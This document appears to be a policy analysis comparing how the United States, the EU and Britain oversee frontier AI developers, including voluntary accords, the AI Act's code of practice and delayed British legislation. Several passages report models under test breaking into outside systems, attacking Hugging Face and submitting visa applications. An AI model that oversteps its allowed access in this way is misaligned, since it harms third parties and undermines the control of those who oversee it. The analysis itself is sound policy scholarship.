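The incidents that led to the accord give critics a good reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already policing themselves, yet all three had disclosed cases in which models under test reached outside systems. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team is little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee is meant to prevent that, but its members owe their duties to the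 company, and a delay that protects the public may cost shareholders money.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". His position leaves room for Congress to pass a statute, which would be unnecessary under Sacks's view that the job is finished.

It is hard to say how much the accord delayed legislation. Senator Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the day of the signing, but the main Senate talks had been in trouble since early September, so the accord was probably more an excuse for the delay than a cause of it.

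### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and build on the accord. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior defence official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Ferguson's presence matters because he could choose to have his commission treat a broken pledge as deception.

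The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". California's law probably would not have required a report, since visa applications are unlikely to raise the risk of a catastrophe. The informal demand therefore covered more than the statute, although the task force's leaders cited no fine for ignoring it.

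The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches and other problems, and the president's science advisers will write a report on risks. Those at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

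Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a strong version of this model. FINRA, a private regulator, can fine American stockbrokers or expel them from the business. But Congress gave that system its legal force. Most brokers have to join, and the commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Without a similar statute, members of an AI body could leave whenever they disliked a decision.

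On December 3, the six signatories agreed to their first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

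The order of these steps is odd. Auditors will start up to a month before the standards exist. The companies set no date for the audits to finish, as Stan points out, so the board committee may review compliance before an auditor has found anything. Each company also appears free to write its own standards. Still, the December promises are easier to check than the accord because they specify what each company will do and by when, so anyone can, for example, ask a company on January 1 who its auditor is.

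### What would make informal review democratic

The people who run the review answer to Trump, who is an elected official. A defender could call this democratic oversight with fewer delays. But voters can judge a president's decisions only if they know about them, and a president's term covers thousands of other issues, so democracies usually expect more from an official who can delay a company's product. The table compares the two informal arrangements with the Illinois law on four of these expectations.

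| | Review before release | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order that cannot compel companies | Signatures | Statute |
| Published criteria | No | One page; companies write the standards | Yes |
| Appeal | No public procedure | None needed, since there is no penalty | A company can contest a fine in court |
| Role of legislators | No vote; committees can ask questions | No vote; committees can ask questions | Both chambers passed it and can amend it |

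The accord does little harm on these measures because it gives officials almost no power. The release review is a bigger problem because it seems to give them a lot of power.

A legal basis defines what officials may consider. If Congress let them delay a model only for severe security risks, they could not lawfully delay one because its developer had criticised the president. The administration has not identified a statute that authorises the review.

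Published criteria let a developer prepare and let outsiders check whether officials treat companies alike. Keeping the tests secret is defensible, because a company could train a model to pass them and an adversary could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But the White House could publish which models the framework covers, who decides, how long a review lasts and where its legal authority comes from without revealing the tests. Protect Democracy has asked for much of this information, and in September it sued four federal bodies to get it.

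Companies may struggle to challenge an informal government request in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can normally review only an agency's final action, and a phone call asking a company to wait may not qualify. The Supreme Court also held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act does not cover the president's own decisions. A formal refusal under a licensing law would be harsher than a request, but a company could challenge it in court.

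Legislative scrutiny is the easiest of the four to improve. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call the task force's leaders to testify and subpoena the framework, although the White House may resist by claiming executive privilege. According to Hashim and colleagues, one of the Democratic bills would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It would give the government more formal power but could also limit how officials use it.

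### Does voluntary practice become law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that good laws begin with them, as companies try out practices, the useful ones spread, and legislators then make those compulsory. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* takes this view and counts the White House commitments among the "building blocks" of a future federal system.

Safety frameworks are the best test of the theory. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own. California made frameworks compulsory for large developers from January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first, and New York and Illinois copied the requirement.

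In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework was voluntary, so OpenAI was free to change it. Under SB 53 a large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the state can fine it for not following the version in force.

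Other voluntary commitments have not become law. Companies committed to outside testing in 2023, but two years later California's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 after industry opposition. Developers have also voluntarily let the government test their models for years, but no American statute requires them to. Legislators seem to have found it easiest to codify the frameworks that companies were already publishing, because they could read and compare them and see that writing one had not seriously harmed any company.

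The theory also depends on a legislature willing to act. California made the frameworks law when Congress had not, and a federal ban on state AI laws would have prevented this. A company that praises voluntary commitments as a first step but supports such a ban is helping to block the laws that are supposed to follow.

Audits under the accord could become compulsory, as frameworks did. Once six companies have hired auditors, they will find it hard to tell Congress that audits are impractical. But the auditors will report to company boards, so legislators may have no findings to read when they decide whether to require audits.

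## The same obstacles in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a binding law on frontier AI developers and the United Kingdom does not, although far fewer institutions can block a British government's legislation. An EU law needs a proposal from the European Commission (the EU's executive), a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most national governments. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year, and no court can strike it down once it becomes law.

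Veto points alone do not explain why oversight stalls. If they did, Britain, which has few of them, would have acted first. Some other obstacle must be stalling oversight there, and it may be doing the same in the United States.

### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use, such as hiring or border control, and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in 2022. The European Parliament's version of the law, adopted in June 2023, added duties for developers of general-purpose models.

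That November, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding duties on the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising young company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral's advocates included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a shareholder.

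Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, argues in *Trojan horses* (2024) that the start-ups' lobbying also served the large American companies. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, weeks after national governments had approved the final text of the AI Act. The timing weakened Mistral's claim to be defending European independence.

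The three governments came close to being able to block the law. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population, so opponents must represent more than 35%. With populations in millions, the three had

(84 + 68 + 59) ÷ 448 ≈ 47%.

But a blocking group also needs at least four countries, so they needed one more. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a law without binding rules for the most powerful models.

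The two sides compromised in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models and respect copyright, but only those with models trained with more than 10^25 operations would have to assess and reduce severe risks. Mistral's models at the time were probably below that threshold. The codes of conduct became a code of practice that companies could follow to show that they were meeting their legal duties. Companies that broke those duties could be fined. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March.

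National governments and their companies therefore weakened the Act without removing its binding duties. Those duties may have survived partly because the model rules were part of a much larger law that most governments wanted, and blocking them would have risked nearly three years of work. Newsom could veto SB 1047 without putting other legislation at risk because the bill dealt only with frontier developers.

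### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act's duties on the most powerful models are short and general, so the code supplies most of the detail. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting from September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part.

Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl called this privileged access. The drafters had a good reason for the workshops, since only the developers could explain how they tested their models. But this also made it hard for anyone else in the process to contradict the developers.

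The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research among the risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies would only have to consider whether other risks applied. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protecting fundamental rights optional. The shorter list is easier to defend if the only aim is frontier oversight, because it covers the dangers most specific to the largest models.

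The final code kept other strict provisions. It requires independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, which California's legislators removed from SB 53 that same summer. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies must also report the theft of a model's weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt, while SB 53 requires no report in that case.

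The experts finished on July 10, 2025, which was 69 days after the Act's deadline and 23 days before the duties began. The American mission to the EU had written to the Commission that spring to object to the draft.

### Who signed

By the start of August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

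Mistral had fought binding rules since 2023. On July 3, 2025, it and more than 40 other European companies asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years, including those on general-purpose models. About a week later, Mistral was among the first companies to say that it would sign the code. It may have concluded that it could no longer stop the rules, or that a detailed code was less risky than a vague statute.

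### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission answered the companies' letter that there would be no pause. But on November 19, 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed other parts of the Act, namely the rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and policing. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

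The Omnibus did not postpone frontier developers' duties on general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. The Omnibus also strengthened oversight in one respect. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Commission's AI Office gains exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, except in some specially supervised sectors. One regulator can therefore usually supervise both a company's chatbot and the model behind it.

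The official reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the AI standards. Under EU product law, a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Businesses worried about having to comply without enough standards or guidance, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. This was a real problem, but companies had some influence over it. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the main standards committee in early 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

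The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start when the standards were complete, or by a final deadline at the latest. This would have given companies a reason to let the standards committee work slowly. Legislators set fixed dates instead. The argument for waiting for standards would have been much weaker for frontier models, because the code of practice already set out how their developers could comply.

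Both governments and companies wanted the delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had influenced the Commission, called in September 2025 for a pause on the high-risk rules. France and Germany asked for a one-year delay that November. The Omnibus was one of ten packages that the Commission proposed after EU leaders called for simpler laws, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes a further exemption for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The Trump administration had criticised European digital rules all year, but its influence on the delay is hard to separate from that of Europe's own worries about growth.

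Legislators separated the AI changes from a wider package and hurried them through so that they would apply before the August deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old rules would have started to apply. It had taken 250 days from proposal to law, compared with 1,198 for the AI Act itself:

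250 ÷ 1,198 ≈ 21%.

Amending a few dates is easier than writing a whole law, so some of this difference was inevitable. But the legislators' speed suggests that EU procedure is slow mainly when governments disagree.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

In the year before its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The panel had no members at first because applications stayed open until mid-September 2025, but it now has 60.

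The gap mattered because models were improving quickly and companies knew that they could not yet be fined. In July 2026, shortly before the gap ended, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to an article cited by Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so his complaint may have been about how late officials found out.

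Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, asking leading developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not answering, a power CAISI does not have.

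The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

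The main legal problem is that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. That argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale in Europe. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the EU's strictest rules will not apply at some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

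The EU had a stronger law to use than California did, but it did not act faster. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, using general consumer and nuisance law. The European Commission, which has a statute written for companies like OpenAI, had not opened a formal case by early December. It had held its powers for only four months, and a careful start may save time in court later.

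The office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes Virkkunen's figure of more than 40 in the safety unit, out of over 140 in the whole office. CAISI's $10 million budget might pay for a similar number of people, about 40. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office adequate resources but doesn't specify how much.

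### Lobbying in Brussels

Organisations report what they spend on lobbying EU institutions in a public register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used it in October 2025 to estimate that the digital industry spent €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Meta spent the most, at €10 million.

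Both groups oppose the industry's influence, but the underlying figures come from the companies. The total covers every digital issue, including competition law, privacy and online content, so it is a poor measure of lobbying on frontier models. It also leaves out lobbying of national governments, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha had most of their success.

Meta's spending allows a rough comparison with Washington. It reported nearly $6 million for April to June 2026, which at the same rate would be

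4 × $6 million = $24 million a year,

about twice what it reported in Brussels. The years and reporting rules differ, so the ratio is only approximate. Lobbying is clearly a large business in both capitals, and the EU passed its law anyway.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won a large majority that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, it then promised to "seek to establish" suitable legislation but named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would come within a year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's AI Safety Institute legal independence.

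In February 2025 The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* reported that ministers were delaying a bill because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies and wanted to stay close to Washington. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

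In June 2025 The Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Members of the House of Lords had been fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Combining the subjects could have produced a better settlement, but it tied the rules for a few frontier developers to a dispute involving publishers and musicians across the country.

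British ministers also risked harming relations with Washington if they regulated AI. In September 2025 the British and American governments signed a technology agreement, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain. Three months later American officials suspended work on the agreement over wider trade disputes, even though Britain had still not introduced an AI bill.

Pressure for a law grew in 2026. On September 14, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for dedicated legislation. The committee, which has members from both houses of Parliament, criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress, so the bill it wants would be broader than the one Labour had promised.

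The next day the government also rejected a much stricter proposal, the Labour MP Alex Sobel's ban on superintelligence. More than 70 members of the two houses had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A bill to impose such a ban has little chance of passing without government support, because the government controls most parliamentary time. Some Fridays are set aside for other members' bills, but if a bill runs out of debating time, a single MP can hold it up by calling out "object". The procedure resembles unanimous consent in the US Senate, but a British government with a majority can avoid it by introducing the bill itself.

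*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers have struggled to agree on which risks a law should cover and how far it should go. On November 30 Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

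There is a case for this order. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. If Britain acted alone, these companies might delay releasing their models there. An international agreement could also cover countries where British law does not apply. However, the G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would be replacing a domestic process that he largely controls with one that any other member, including the United States, can veto.

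California and the EU acted without waiting for an agreement, and developers still sell their models in both places. Britain could also prepare a bill while it negotiates, because a country that already requires incident reports can show others how the requirement works.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models, make developers report incidents or stop a dangerous model. Britain does have expertise, and its institute is among the best-funded government testing bodies in the world. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's $10 million budget is one-eighth of the British institute's, which would give the institute about $80 million a year. But a company can still refuse to let the institute test a model.

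### The three systems compared

| Obstacle | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where measures stop | Committees, floor votes, 60-vote threshold, governors' vetoes | Bargaining between national governments and Parliament | Government does not introduce a bill |
| Election money | Super PACs can spend without limit | No equivalent; national rules vary | Legal limits on campaign spending |
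| Constitutional litigation | Courts can suspend a law, often on free-speech grounds | Companies mostly challenge decisions and fines | Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament |
| Override of lower-level laws | Attempts to displace state laws, at first with no duties in return | EU rules displace national ones but impose duties | Not a significant obstacle |
| Delay | Up to 18 months before duties start | One year between duties and enforcement | More than two years without the promised bill |
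| Competitiveness argument | China will overtake American companies | American and Chinese companies are already ahead | Investment and good relations with Washington |
| Dependence on companies | Federal testing by agreement | Developers helped to shape the code, but officials can demand information | Testing by agreement |

Election money is the obstacle most clearly specific to the United States. France bans companies from funding candidates, and Britain limits what parties and outside campaigners can spend before an election. No European legislator has faced opposition spending close to the $8 million that the super PAC Leading the Future used against Alex Bores. But Britain has no frontier AI law even without such spending, so removing super PACs from American politics would not guarantee that the United States passes one.

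Companies can challenge EU laws in court, but they more often contest a regulator's decision. These cases can take even longer than American fights over injunctions. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and the EU's highest court confirmed in 2024 that most of the decision was invalid. The AI Office can expect similar challenges to any large fine.

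The EU's AI Act also stops member states from setting many rules of their own, but unlike the American moratorium of 2025, it puts binding duties in their place. National governments also negotiated and voted on the Act, whereas American state legislatures have no vote in Congress.

Delay and dependence on company expertise hamper oversight in all three systems, but to different degrees. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because standards were late, but a code written largely by independent experts allowed its frontier rules to start on time. The AI Office still depends on companies to explain their models, though its power to fine those that refuse reduces that dependence.

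The competitiveness argument may be the hardest to overcome, because one country's delay gives the next a reason to delay. American companies warn about China, while France and Germany worried about America and China, and British ministers waited for Washington. The EU is the main exception so far. If its first investigations make companies contain their models better without driving them out of Europe, ministers in London will find it harder to say that they cannot act alone.
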